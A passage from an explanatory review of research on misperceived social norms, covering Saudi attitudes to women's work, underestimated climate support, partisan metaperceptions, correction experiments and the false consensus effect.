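|---|---|---|
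| Signed wife up for the service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of support among neighbours | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in employment, which the study was too small to measure well. The increase in sign-ups came from men who had not overestimated support, whose rate rose from 21% to 34%. Among men who had overestimated it, the rate went from 31% to 28%, which is no clear change. The theory predicts this pattern, but the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant.

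Bursztyn and colleagues then worked with a survey company that was offering about 300 women a day's work. The women could make calls from home or earn 20% more by interviewing people in shopping malls. When the company told some of them that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home, the share choosing the mall job rose by 15 percentage points, from 18%. The share who turned up for it rose by 11 points, from 15%.

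The Riyadh men's average guess was 63%, which means they typically knew that most of the room agreed with them but not how large the majority was. This is a smaller error than descriptions of pluralistic ignorance often imply. The average fell below half only in the later phone calls, when men who had been shown no information guessed about their neighbours in general. Correcting people's estimates can therefore matter even when they already know which side is in the majority.

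The men may have misjudged each other because they didn't talk about the subject. In another national survey, many men said they rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives. Those men made very large errors, while men who often discussed it made very small ones. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimate among male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family, so people who underestimate support for a woman's right to work don't necessarily make the same error about working mothers.

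### Climate change

The most widespread example concerns climate change. Andre and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming. While 69% said they would, people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. The average guess was too low in every country. According to Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*, a majority was willing in 114 of the countries, but in 110 of those, most people thought fewer than half of their compatriots were.

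People can say yes in a survey without giving any money, so Andre and colleagues compared survey answers with real donations in a separate US sample. People who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more to a climate charity than people who said they wouldn't. Some of the 26-point gap may still come from the question format.

Americans make a similar mistake about specific policies. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 people to estimate national opinion and compared their answers with same-year polls that used the same policy descriptions.

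| View | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43.3% |
| Support a carbon tax returned to the public through tax breaks | 67% | 36.6% |
| Support wind and solar projects on public land | 80% | 43.4% |
| Support 100% renewable electricity | 66% | 39.5% |
| Support the Green New Deal, a package of climate and jobs measures | 66% | 37.9% |

Here most people did mistake the majority view for a minority one. Republicans' estimates were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', which fits social projection, but Democrats also guessed below 50% on every item. In the cases Sparkman and colleagues could compare, people were no more accurate about their own state than about the whole country. Their estimates of support among all Americans were close to actual support among Republicans, and even lower on the carbon tax and public land.

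These surveys show that people misjudge each other's views, but not that people are hiding them. Supporters of a carbon tax might keep quiet because they think they are outnumbered. They might also speak freely while everyone bases their guesses on old polls, news coverage of opponents or the absence of new laws. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, notes that public behaviour and institutions can sustain a mistaken belief about a norm after private attitudes have changed. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence of what people say in public as well as what they think.

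### When revealing private opinion changes behaviour

Kuran explains sudden change by assuming that people differ in how many others must speak out before they will. Imagine ten councillors who all privately dislike a dress code. One will object alone, a second will object if one other person has, a third needs two others, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first objection prompts the second, and soon all ten have spoken. Now suppose the second councillor needs two others instead of one. The first councillor objects, nobody joins in, and the dress code stays. An anonymous survey would find unanimous opposition in both councils, so nobody could use it to predict which one was about to change.

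Revolutions are hard to use as a test of this theory because, as Kuran points out, people who were content with a government have good reason to claim after it falls that they always opposed it. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers record private opinions first. But the Saudi and Princeton studies measured how individuals responded to information, and didn't test whether one person's change set off another's.

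Publishing the survey would probably help the stalled council, since all ten would learn that others shared their view. But publishing a survey can only help people who are held back by the fear of being alone in their view. This may be why the approach worked in Riyadh. Most of the men already supported women's work, their neighbours' possible disapproval mattered to them, and a wife could apply for a job straight away. Getting the job also depended on employers, which may be why the effect on employment was smaller and less certain.

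The effect of correcting misperceptions is harder to judge for climate change. In the survey of 125 countries, people were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing to contribute for each extra percentage point of support they perceived. If perceptions caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap between perceived and actual support would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willing people may assume that others are like them, in which case correcting people's guesses would have much less effect.

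In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) tested 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants underestimated how many of their compatriots believed that humans contribute to climate change. The gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Telling participants the real figures had little effect, though it may have made believers slightly more willing to express their opinion (estimated effect 0.05, 90% credible interval −0.02 to 0.11).

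This doesn't contradict the Saudi result. The errors were mostly smaller, and the figures described what people believe, not what they would do or approve of. Changing one's lifestyle is also inconvenient, however many people agree that the climate is warming. Similarly, in the studies Bursztyn and Yang reviewed, corrections usually changed people's beliefs about others, but large changes in behaviour often appeared only when researchers measured it immediately afterwards. The effect on job applications in Riyadh, seen months after the session, was therefore unusually lasting.

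Timing also matters, because private dissent may not last. Kuran argues that when one generation hides its objections, the next hears only arguments for the existing system and may come to support it sincerely. Publishing an honest survey at that point would strengthen the norm.

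## How much of the measured gap is real, and whether correcting it matters

Anything that distorts either people's guesses or the group's own survey answers can create a perception gap or change its size. Critics have pointed to people's caution when they are unsure of a percentage, the format of the questions, guesses that change from one month to the next, and careless or dishonest answers from the group. Some well-known errors shrink a lot when researchers check for these problems, while others barely change.

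### Unsure people guess towards the middle

*People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are*, in Scientific American, describes a YouGov survey in which Americans guessed that 30% of the country's population lives in New York City. The true figure is 3%. They made the same error about gay and lesbian adults, with an average guess of 30% and a true share of 3%. Prejudice or television can hardly explain the error about New Yorkers, though either might explain the one about gay people.

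*Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) attributes such errors to how people handle uncertainty. Someone who sees three very tall trees of an unfamiliar species should guess that the species is taller than most, but not as tall as those three, which may be unusual. The same reasoning applies to percentages. An American who has met almost no Cambodian Americans (about 0.07% of the population) has reason to think the group is tiny, but also knows that most groups are bigger than that. A sensible guess combines the two and is too high.

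People also seem to judge proportions by their odds, on a logarithmic scale. The odds of a 20% share are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 for a share of 50%, about −1.4 for 20% and about −2.8 for 6%, so on this scale 20% is as far from 50% as it is from 6%. Landy and colleagues' formula takes a weighted average of logits:

$$\text{logit}(\text{estimate}) = g \times \text{logit}(\text{truth}) + (1 - g) \times \text{logit}(\text{prior})$$

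The prior is the share a person would guess without specific information about the group, and $g$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on what they know about it. Suppose $g$ is 0.5 and the prior is 50%. The logit of 50% is 0, so the formula halves the logit of the true share. A true share of 3% has a logit of −3.48, which becomes −1.74, or about 15%. For a true share of 69%, the logit goes from 0.80 to 0.40, which is about 60%.

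The people in YouGov's survey made larger errors than this, but a weight of 0.26 fits their guesses closely:

| Group | True share | Formula ($g$ = 0.26, prior 50%) | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 0.6% | 21% | 21% |
| Gay or lesbian | 3% | 29% | 30% |
| Living in New York City | 3% | 29% | 30% |
| Bisexual | 4% | 30% | 29% |
| Black | 12% | 37% | 41% |

The formula should match these guesses to some extent, because 0.26 is the value that fits them. But the same value fits all five groups, and the formula doesn't include race, sexuality or politics.

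Landy and colleagues tested the formula on a 2014 Ipsos MORI poll in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the size of groups such as Muslims, immigrants, the unemployed and people over 65. Of the 98 national averages, 95 were too high for a small group or too low for a large one. The averages were typically 17 percentage points from the truth but only 6 from the formula's predictions. In a second survey, of 38,339 people in 20 European countries, estimates of the foreign-born share were typically 9 points from the truth and 5 from the formula's predictions. In the Ipsos poll, the average guess for immigrants was too high in all 14 countries, and in some it was eight times the true share. But in most of them it was still lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size, which is hard to explain by fear of immigrants.

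*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. The formula far outperformed explanations based on bias towards particular groups, and people made the same errors when estimating how many Americans have a valid passport or own a washing machine.

People may still be poorly informed. The formula shows that their errors resemble those of someone who knows the facts but answers cautiously. Someone who knows very little would put even more weight on the prior and make a larger error in the same direction. Landy and colleagues accept that they can't tell these cases apart. For example, people who feel threatened by minorities give higher estimates of those groups' size, which could come from hostility or from being less sure.

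The formula explains some perception gaps between American parties better than others. In Ahler and Sood's survey of who belongs to each party, the eight groups make up 18% of their parties on average. With a weight of 0.26, the formula predicts an average guess of about 38%, and the actual average was 39%. Stereotypes about parties may therefore have little to do with the overall size of the error, though they still affect some individual items. For example, Democrats guessed that 44% of Republicans earn over $250,000, while the formula predicts only 27%.

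The formula explains less of the error about opinions. Democrats' guesses about the seven statements in More in Common's 2019 survey were 19 points too low on average. The formula would produce an error of 7 points with a weight of 0.5, or 11 points with a weight of 0.26.

A pull towards 50% also can't move a guess past 50%, however unsure people are. Andre and colleagues' climate survey found that 69% of people would give up some income, while the average guess was 43%. With $g$ at 0.5, the formula can produce 43% only if the prior is about 20%. There is good reason to expect a prior near 50%, because researchers could just as well ask how many people would refuse to contribute, and the shares for a question and its reverse always average 50%. Someone could still have a lower prior for anything that costs money, but that would be a pessimistic belief about other people, and the formula was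 supposed to explain the gap without one. The same problem applies to Democrats' guess that 39% of Republicans value respect for people they disagree with, when the actual share is 85%.

### Whether people notice minorities more

Kardosh and Sklar (2026) offer a rival explanation in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*. They argue that people notice and remember whatever is rare, and so overestimate the size of minorities. Their evidence comes from experiments they published with colleagues in 2022, in which participants looked at sets of Black and White faces and judged the proportions. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average guess was above 50%. Participants also overestimated the share of Black faces in sets that were 25% Black more than the share of White faces in sets that were 25% White. Kardosh and Sklar say that neither result would be expected if guesses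 were pulled towards the size of a typical minority.

The comparison between Black and White faces has a serious problem because the experiment showed the faces on a white background, where darker faces stand out. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) pointed this out in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, using white and black backgrounds, and found that changing the background could reverse the result. In further experiments with 195 people, light and dark grey discs produced the same pattern as the faces. The extra overestimation of Black faces therefore need not reflect anything people know about race. Contrast might also have raised the guesses for the 45% sets, but Gayet and colleagues didn't test that.

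Kardosh and Sklar accept that noticing and caution probably both contribute. Noticing could help explain the climate gap if opponents of climate action are more conspicuous than supporters. Geiger and colleagues found that people in all 11 countries they studied overestimated the number of climate sceptics. But opinions aren't visible the way faces are, so people notice a minority opinion only when someone voices it, and the experiments with faces can't show how often people do that.

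### How the question affects the answer

Asking for a single number also makes the parties look further apart. Dias and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to place 20 tokens, each representing one party member, and others to give one number for each party.

| Issue | Real gap between the parties | Gap guessed with tokens | Gap guessed with one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
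| Border control | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Abortion | 3.7 | 5.2 | 6.4 |

People exaggerated the gap by an average of 2.7 points when they answered with one number and by 1.5 when they answered with tokens, so the format accounts for a little under half of the error.

The same researchers found almost no exaggeration in a separate sample of 2,069 people chosen to resemble American adults. Democrats were off by less than a tenth of a point about the average member of either party, and so were Republicans about the average Democrat. Republicans placed their own party about a quarter of a point too far to the right. The comparison of formats used people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who may have differed from the general public in ways that affected their guesses.

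Many people in the representative sample probably placed the parties too close together, and their errors offset those of people who placed them too far apart. The sample's near-zero error therefore doesn't mean that most people were accurate. Offsetting errors would explain a result in the study's online appendix. After adjustments for age, education and other characteristics, people who scored highest on a three-question test of numerical skill placed the parties about 2 points further apart than the lowest scorers did, yet were about half a point closer to the truth.

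Participants tended to place extreme tokens first and moderate ones later. This suggests that quick answers reflect whoever comes to mind first, and that people know about the moderates but need longer to recall them. Dias and colleagues conclude that single-number questions measure stereotypes of the parties rather than beliefs about their members as a whole.

People may still act on stereotypes. Ahler and Sood, in *Measuring Perceptions of Numerical Strength of Salient and Stereotypical Groups*, argue that a quick answer is likely to be closest to the belief someone normally uses, and that more time lets them correct it in ways they wouldn't in everyday life. Voters rarely imagine 20 members of the other party before they react to a headline. The tokens may therefore measure what people can work out about their opponents, while asking for a single number measures what they usually assume.

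Ahler and Sood also explain how a guess about one group can hide an error about another. For the Republicans who earn over $250,000,

$$P(\text{rich} \mid \text{Republican}) = \frac{P(\text{Republican} \mid \text{rich}) \times P(\text{rich})}{P(\text{Republican})}$$

Someone could overestimate the share of Republicans who are rich because they think rich people are more likely to be Republican than they are, which is an error about politics. They could also overestimate how many Americans are rich, which has nothing to do with parties and would make their guess about Democrats too high as well. Researchers need to ask people what share of all Americans are rich to tell these errors apart.

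Explaining what percentages mean can change people's estimates of group sizes. In spring 2025, YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the size of five groups. Half of them first read that 3% of adults is about 7.8 million people, roughly the population of Washington State, and that 20% is one adult in five. Their guesses were generally lower, which made them more accurate for transgender people and gun owners but less accurate for people with pets or cars. Their average error across the five groups was higher.

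The choice of categories matters too. Geiger and colleagues asked about two views separately. Participants in all 11 countries underestimated how many people think humans are partly responsible for climate change, but in four countries, including China, they overestimated how many think humans are the main cause. The same study could therefore be reported as showing that people underestimate or overestimate their compatriots' acceptance of climate science, depending on the question.

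Paying people for accurate answers tests whether they are giving answers they don't believe, such as an unflattering figure about a party they dislike. Ahler and Sood report that payment can halve the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions with political implications, such as whether unemployment rose under a Democratic president. Payment seems to have less effect on guesses about people. Bursztyn and Yang found errors about as common with payment as without, and Puryear and colleagues found that a bonus made no significant difference.

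Dias and colleagues told some participants that placing their tokens more accurately would improve their chance of winning $100. The prize didn't affect how widely they spread the tokens, but in some cases it made the average less extreme, by up to 1.8 points. That second finding is shaky because, for about half of the study, a fault stopped the survey from recording prize-eligible answers about the other party. The effect was smaller among the 927 people who took part after the researchers fixed the fault.

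### Guesses that change from month to month

Many people seem to have no settled view of their opponents. In *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked 9,810 Americans who supported one of the two main parties whether the other party supports political violence and undemocratic practices. One person's answers often moved by 16 to 23 percentage points between surveys, while hostility to the other party stayed fairly stable, according to *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024). Dias, Aarslew and colleagues conclude that people hold these beliefs too weakly for them to be an important cause of hostility. They add that for many people the normal movement in a single month would far exceed the effect of any correction.

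Guesses that change over time can still all be wrong in the same direction. If 10% of a party supports something and an opponent guesses 40% in March, 60% in April and 45% in May, the guesses vary by 20 points but are all at least 30 points too high. So the panel casts doubt on the idea that each person has a fixed false number in mind, but not on the finding that people's guesses are usually too high.

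It is harder to say what the instability means for hostility. If people's beliefs really change that much and their hostility doesn't, the beliefs can't affect it much. But some of the change may be noise from people turning a vague impression, such as "quite a lot of them", into a percentage. In that case, the impression could be as stable as the hostility. Noise also makes a real relationship look weaker. Suppose the correlation between the underlying belief and hostility is 0.4, but only half of the variation in people's guesses reflects the belief. Even with a perfect measure of hostility, a survey would find a correlation of only about 0.28 (0.4 × √0.5).

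Comparing people with each other doesn't solve this, because Lees and colleagues show that what holds between people may not hold for one person over time. For instance, posting about politics online can be unrelated to a belief across people, even though one person's belief changes as their posting does. To find out whether a belief causes hostility, researchers have to change the belief.

### Whether the group's own answers are reliable

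Some people who report their own views in these surveys don't read the questions. This matters most for rare views. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports that majorities of both parties oppose every violation of democratic norms in its survey, and that 17.2% of Democrats and 21.6% of Republicans support exactly one. If 5% of the people in such a survey clicked yes or no at random, they would create about 2.5% support for something that nobody supports. If the survey found 8% support, the real figure would be just under 6%.

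Careless answers of this kind raise the measured figure towards the guess, which makes guessers look more accurate than they are. They also make percentage comparisons unreliable. For example, a guess of 30% is 275% higher than the measured 8% but about 420% higher than the real figure. In percentage points, the error changes only from 22 to 24.

Careless guessing has the opposite effect. If 80% of people know that a group makes up 3% of the population and the other 20% type a random number between 0 and 100, the average guess will be about 12%. The cautious guessing that Landy and colleagues describe could produce the same average. They had only national averages from the Ipsos poll, so they couldn't check how many individuals' guesses fit the formula.

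Dishonest answers are a bigger threat to the findings. If some partisans support violence but won't admit it, opponents who guess a high number could be closer to the truth than the survey. The amount of dishonesty needed to explain a gap varies from one gap to another. For the gap on climate contributions, about 38% of the people who said they would pay would have to be insincere. Existing checks don't suggest that much dishonesty. In Saudi Arabia, men's support for women working was almost the same when they could answer without revealing their own view, and Americans who said they would contribute to climate action donated more than those who said they wouldn't. But neither check covered partisan violence, which people have more reason to lie about.

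### Which errors survive

The gap is most clearly real where people mistake a majority for a minority. A pull towards 50% can't produce that error, and insincere answers could produce it only if they were very common.

The tendency to underestimate disagreement within a party also holds up well. In Dias and colleagues' study, people understated the standard deviation by about 1.4 to 1.6 points, and neither the $100 prize nor numerical skill made a difference. Participants also didn't pile up their tokens on every subject, as they might have if they were tired of placing them. They correctly drew narrow distributions for fans of two baseball teams and wide ones for people's preference for blue or pink.

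People are also further off about opponents than about their own side when they answer the same question. In Puryear and colleagues' study, people thought that 13.2% of their own party and 22.8% of the other approved of blatant moral wrongs. This difference is probably real, but it may come from people being less sure about strangers rather than from contempt. If about 6% of each party approves, the formula gives these guesses with a weight of 0.68 for one's own party and 0.44 for the other.

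The evidence that people exaggerate the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican is weaker. Westfall and colleagues, among others, found that people estimate this distance at roughly twice its real size, but these studies asked for single numbers. When people gave their estimates using tokens, the exaggeration was smaller in one sample and absent in another, so researchers shouldn't treat "twice the real gap" as a fixed feature of how Americans see the parties.

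### What happens when researchers correct the error

If Democrats dislike Republicans partly because they overestimate Republican extremism, showing them the real figures should reduce the dislike. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) reported some of the most encouraging results in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*. Their studies covered 4,741 people, before and after the 2020 election and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Participants overestimated their opponents' support for violence and willingness to engage in it by 245% to 442%. A short correction reduced participants' own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to engage in it by 44% in another, where the effect was still significant about a month later.

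These reductions are relative to a starting level. If support starts at 10 on a 100-point scale, a 34% cut is 3.4 points.

Alia Braley, Gabriel Lenz and colleagues applied the same idea to democratic norms in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (2023). They argue that people who value democracy may still break its rules if they expect the other side to break them first, so learning that most opponents want to keep the rules should make them less willing to do so. *In a time of bitter polarization, Berkeley researchers find a promising solution* (Lempinen, 2024) reports that this correction did better than the other treatments in a large comparative experiment published in *Science*. Of the 25 treatments tested, six reduced support for undemocratic practices, by up to 5.8 percentage points, and five reduced support for partisan violence, by up to 2.8 points.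 Dislike of the other party fell under 23 of the treatments, including some that showed participants likeable people with different politics.

James Druckman, who had worked with Mernyk on the studies of partisan violence, then tested whether a correction still works when people hear something that conflicts with it. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) reports that it had no effect in those conditions. A survey can keep out conflicting information for a few minutes, but people who follow politics hear a lot about the worst behaviour on the other side, so this is a serious limitation.

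Dias, Aarslew and colleagues were more sceptical still. They combined 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and found only weak evidence that corrections work. They then ran their own experiments with 2,846 people, correcting beliefs about who belongs to the other party, what its members think about policy and whether they support undemocratic practices. The corrections had no consistent effect on hostility, support for violence or support for undemocratic practices. Some participants saw false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought. They changed their guesses to match but became no more hostile, which shows that beliefs moved easily in both directions without changing attitudes.

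Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) reports a similar result from a later analysis. Researchers at the Polarization Research Lab, which Westwood directs, combined 25 studies of 77 treatments for partisan hostility and found them largely ineffective as a lasting remedy. The treatments also included conversations with opponents and calls for civility from party leaders, so the overall result is weaker evidence about corrections in particular.

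Some researchers corrected one belief and measured an unrelated attitude, but that doesn't fully explain why the results disagree. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues corrected beliefs about undemocratic practices, measured support for such practices and still found no consistent effect. Timing may have mattered, since Mernyk and colleagues ran their study around the time of a disputed election and a riot, when violence by the other side could have seemed a more immediate threat. Together, the experiments suggest that a correction can lower support for breaking democratic rules by a few points when nothing contradicts it, but that misperceptions explain little of why partisans dislike each other.

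Corrections about the size of a group seem to matter even less. YouGov showed half of its participants the true figures before asking about gun laws and access to bathrooms for transgender people, and their views hardly differed from the other half's. But Kardosh and Sklar report that in one of their experiments, people who knew the true share of a minority were more supportive of policies to promote diversity. Most Americans have already taken sides on the issues YouGov asked about, so the figures may have been less likely to change their minds.

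Some corrections change how people treat opponents more than how they feel about them. In research described by the University of Michigan, correcting stereotypes about the other party's competence and trustworthiness didn't substantially change dislike, but people then made less of a distinction between the parties in how they treated others. Puryear's *Overestimation of Opponents’ Immorality Fuels Political Divide* reports an experiment with 202 people in the southeastern United States. Learning that a particular opponent condemned basic moral wrongs made them less likely to see that person as less than human and slightly more interested in joining an organization that brings the parties together. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes an experiment in which Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel became more opposed to violence after learning that the other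 group overwhelmingly opposes it.

Corrections could also target beliefs about how varied a party's members are, rather than where the average member stands. In Dias and colleagues' surveys, people who saw more variety in the other party liked it more, even among those who placed its average member at the same point. Lelkes, in *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans' attitudes*, says that correcting beliefs about variety reduces hostility and makes the other party seem less threatening. This approach is promising because the error is large and doesn't depend on the question format, but it still needs to be tested against competing information, which weakened the earlier results.

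Another possibility is to correct what people believe about their own side. In Riyadh, men acted on the true figures because they no longer worried about what their neighbours would think, and partisans may have a similar worry. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes studies by You and Lee in which partisans felt more pressure to hate the other party than most partisans wanted. Correcting that impression reduced both hostility and support for violence. *Partisans Overestimate Their Side's Intolerance* reports four studies with 7,082 people, in which Democrats and Republicans both overestimated how extreme their fellow partisans were, especially in opposing friendship and cooperation with the other party. Correcting this made the least accurate participants more tolerant. People who saw their own side as more extreme were more nervous about sharing their opinions and did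 so less often, so the moderates who could have corrected the impression were keeping quiet.

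## What produces the errors

Few people have seen a survey of the group they are guessing about, so they have to rely on their own opinion, the people they know, their idea of what makes the group different, and the political talk they hear. Each of these can mislead them in predictable ways, even when they reason fairly well.

### Using one's own opinion as evidence

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit. After deciding in private, they estimated what percentage of their peers would agree. Sixty percent of the students agreed to wear the board. Those who agreed had guessed 62% on average, and those who refused had guessed 33%.

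In the false consensus effect, people who make a choice think it is more common than people who make the opposite choice think it is. They may still believe they are in the minority. Ross and colleagues point out that someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but probably finds it less odd than the rest of us do.

The table separates the two signs and adds three choices that other students only read about.

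| Choice | Share who made it | Average guess by those who made it | Average guess by the others | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear the "Eat at Joe's" sign | 70% | 61% | 43% | 18 |
| Wear the "Repent" sign | 50% | 64% | 23% | 40 |
| Let a supermarket use a film of you praising it | 66% | 76% | 57% | 18 |
| Vote for individual essays over group essays | 80% | 67% | 46% | 22 |
| Pay a speeding fine instead of contesting it | 46% | 72% | 52% | 20 |

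The effect appears on many other subjects. When Ross and colleagues asked students about 34 of their own traits, habits and expectations, their guesses about other students differed in the expected direction on 32 of them. Students who preferred brown bread thought 53% of students did, while those who preferred white bread thought 37% preferred brown. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall. In grocery-shopping data on the research blog Data Colada, buyers of every product gave a higher estimate of how many people buy it than non-buyers did.

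Ross and colleagues regarded the effect as a bias, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued from 1989 onwards that much of it is sound reasoning. In *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999), he imagines two people who each draw one chip from a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. If one draws blue and the other draws red, they should give different estimates of how many chips are blue. If one chip shouldn't change an estimate, neither should the next, and they would learn nothing even from 100,000 chips. A person's own opinion is also a sample of one, and they have no reason to ignore it just because it is theirs.

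The size of the justified difference depends on what people expected beforehand. Suppose they considered every level of support from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If they then observe $n$ people, of whom $k$ support something, their best estimate of support is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

A supporter who knows only their own view has $k = 1$ and $n = 1$, and should guess 2/3. An opponent has $k = 0$ and $n = 1$, and should guess 1/3. Their guesses differ by 33 points although neither has made a mistake, and are close to the 62% and 33% in the sandwich-board study.

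Across all possible levels of support, this way of guessing also cuts the mean squared error by a third compared with always guessing 50%. But it does better only when true support is below about 30% or above about 70%. On more evenly divided questions, people would be closer to the truth if they ignored their own view and said 50%.

The 33-point figure depends on assuming a uniform prior. Dawes gives an example with three people and two statements, where one person agrees with the first statement and two agree with the second. People should then guess 5/9 for a statement they agree with and 4/9 for one they don't, a gap of only 11 points. If the true shares average 50%, the justified gap is four times their variance (with shares written as fractions), so a standard deviation of 16 points justifies a gap of about 10 points. The gaps of around 20 points in the table could therefore be reasonable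 or about twice as large as they should be, depending on how much the students had reason to expect the shares to vary. Only the gap for the "Repent" sign is too large even for a uniform prior, and it comes from just 40 students.

Projection can make people more accurate. Dawes describes a study in which students in Oregon guessed how most students at Berkeley had answered a personality questionnaire. They were quite accurate when they guessed that the majority agreed with them, and no better than chance when they guessed that it didn't.

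### Giving oneself too much weight

Dawes accepted that people make a real error if they give their own view more weight than another person's. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, found that people do this. They asked 97 students at Brown University whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and then showed them the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random. The stranger's answer was as good evidence as the student's own. Yet students' own answers made a difference of 21 points to their final estimates of how many people agree, and the stranger's less than 10. When the two answers conflicted, they should have cancelled out, but students who agreed with the statement guessed 59% and those who disagreed guessed 47%.

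In another experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and imagined meeting one, then 3, then 20 participants who had all agreed to wear the sign. After 20 meetings, a person's own preference should hardly matter. Dawes's formula puts agreement at 96% for someone who would also have agreed and 91% for someone who would have refused. The students guessed 67% and 52%, a gap of 15 points instead of 4.

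Some of this comes from a general reluctance to learn from samples. When Krueger and Clement asked other students to imagine drawing 20 blue chips in a row from an urn, the students guessed that 84% of the chips were blue, while the formula gives 95%. Students may also have doubted that 20 people they happened to meet were a random sample. That would explain why their estimates stayed below 90%, but not why they kept relying on their own preference, which is no more random a sample.

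In a study by Krueger and Clement, neither warning people about the bias nor showing them the true figures reliably reduced it. The researchers asked 122 students what share of American adults would agree with each of 40 personality statements. Some students first read an explanation of the bias, some saw the true figure after each guess, and some got both. Students' own answers correlated 0.18 with the true figures but 0.35 with their guesses, so they relied on their own answers more than they should have. Still, they would have done even worse without projection. Their guesses correlated only 0.07 with the true figures, and that correlation disappeared once the researchers adjusted for students' own answers.

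Supporters and opponents may also interpret the same question differently. Someone who hears "stricter immigration rules" and thinks of background checks may support them and assume that most people would, while someone who thinks of deportations may oppose them and assume that most people would too. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger effects on questions that left more room for interpretation, which suggests that some false consensus comes from misjudging how others understand the question.

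Projection explains much less about how people see opponents. Krueger and Clement cite an earlier study in which people over-projected onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto the other gender. Projection also doesn't explain why partisans overestimate how much the other party dislikes them. The two parties dislike each other about equally, so partisans who assumed their opponents felt as they did would be roughly right.

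### Generalizing from people one knows

Most people know more than their own opinion, because they also know their friends, relatives and colleagues. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2018), in *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment*, propose that people estimate what a population is like by thinking of people they know. Friends tend to be alike, a pattern called homophily, so people try to correct for it by leaving out those who are most like themselves. They then judge how many of the others have the characteristic in question, but fail to recall some of them:

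$$\text{estimate} = r \times \frac{\text{people in the sample with the characteristic}}{\text{people in the sample}}$$

where $r$ is the chance of recalling someone who has it. In Galesic and colleagues' example, 60% of a population votes red and 40% votes blue. Everyone leaves out the 10% of their contacts who are most like them, and $r$ is 0.9.

| Estimating the red vote | Red voter, similar friends | Blue voter, similar friends | Red voter, mixed friends | Blue voter, mixed friends |
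|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red voters among their contacts | 72% | 42% | 63% | 56% |
| After leaving out the most similar 10% | 69% | 47% | 59% | 62% |
| Final estimate | 62% | 42% | 53% | 56% |

When friends are similar, red voters give a higher estimate of red's support than blue voters do, which is false consensus. When friends are mixed, the correction for similarity is too strong and blue voters give the higher estimate, a reversal psychologists call false uniqueness. Dawes's argument can't explain this reversal, because it implies that a person's own support should always raise their estimate.

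Galesic and colleagues found both patterns when they asked 50 Americans and 50 Germans about ten characteristics. False consensus appeared on six of the ten in the United States but on only two in Germany, and false uniqueness appeared on the rest. False consensus was larger for characteristics that friends tended to share, with correlations of 0.50 in the United States and 0.61 in Germany. These correlations are imprecise because each comes from ten characteristics, but they support the prediction that sets this model apart from pure projection.

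People also seem to know their own contacts well. In a national Dutch sample, participants described both their contacts and the whole population on characteristics such as income, education and health. If people describe their contacts accurately, the average of those descriptions should be close to the true population figures. It was, with a typical correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.57 for direct estimates of the population. People whose contacts were more representative also gave better estimates of the population (r = 0.30). This suggests that much of the error comes from generalizing to strangers rather than from misjudging contacts.

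The model predicts that false consensus depends on which group the question mentions. Forgetting lowers the estimate for that group, so asking red voters about red voters should shrink false consensus, and asking them about blue voters should increase it. Galesic and colleagues found this pattern among 104 Americans.

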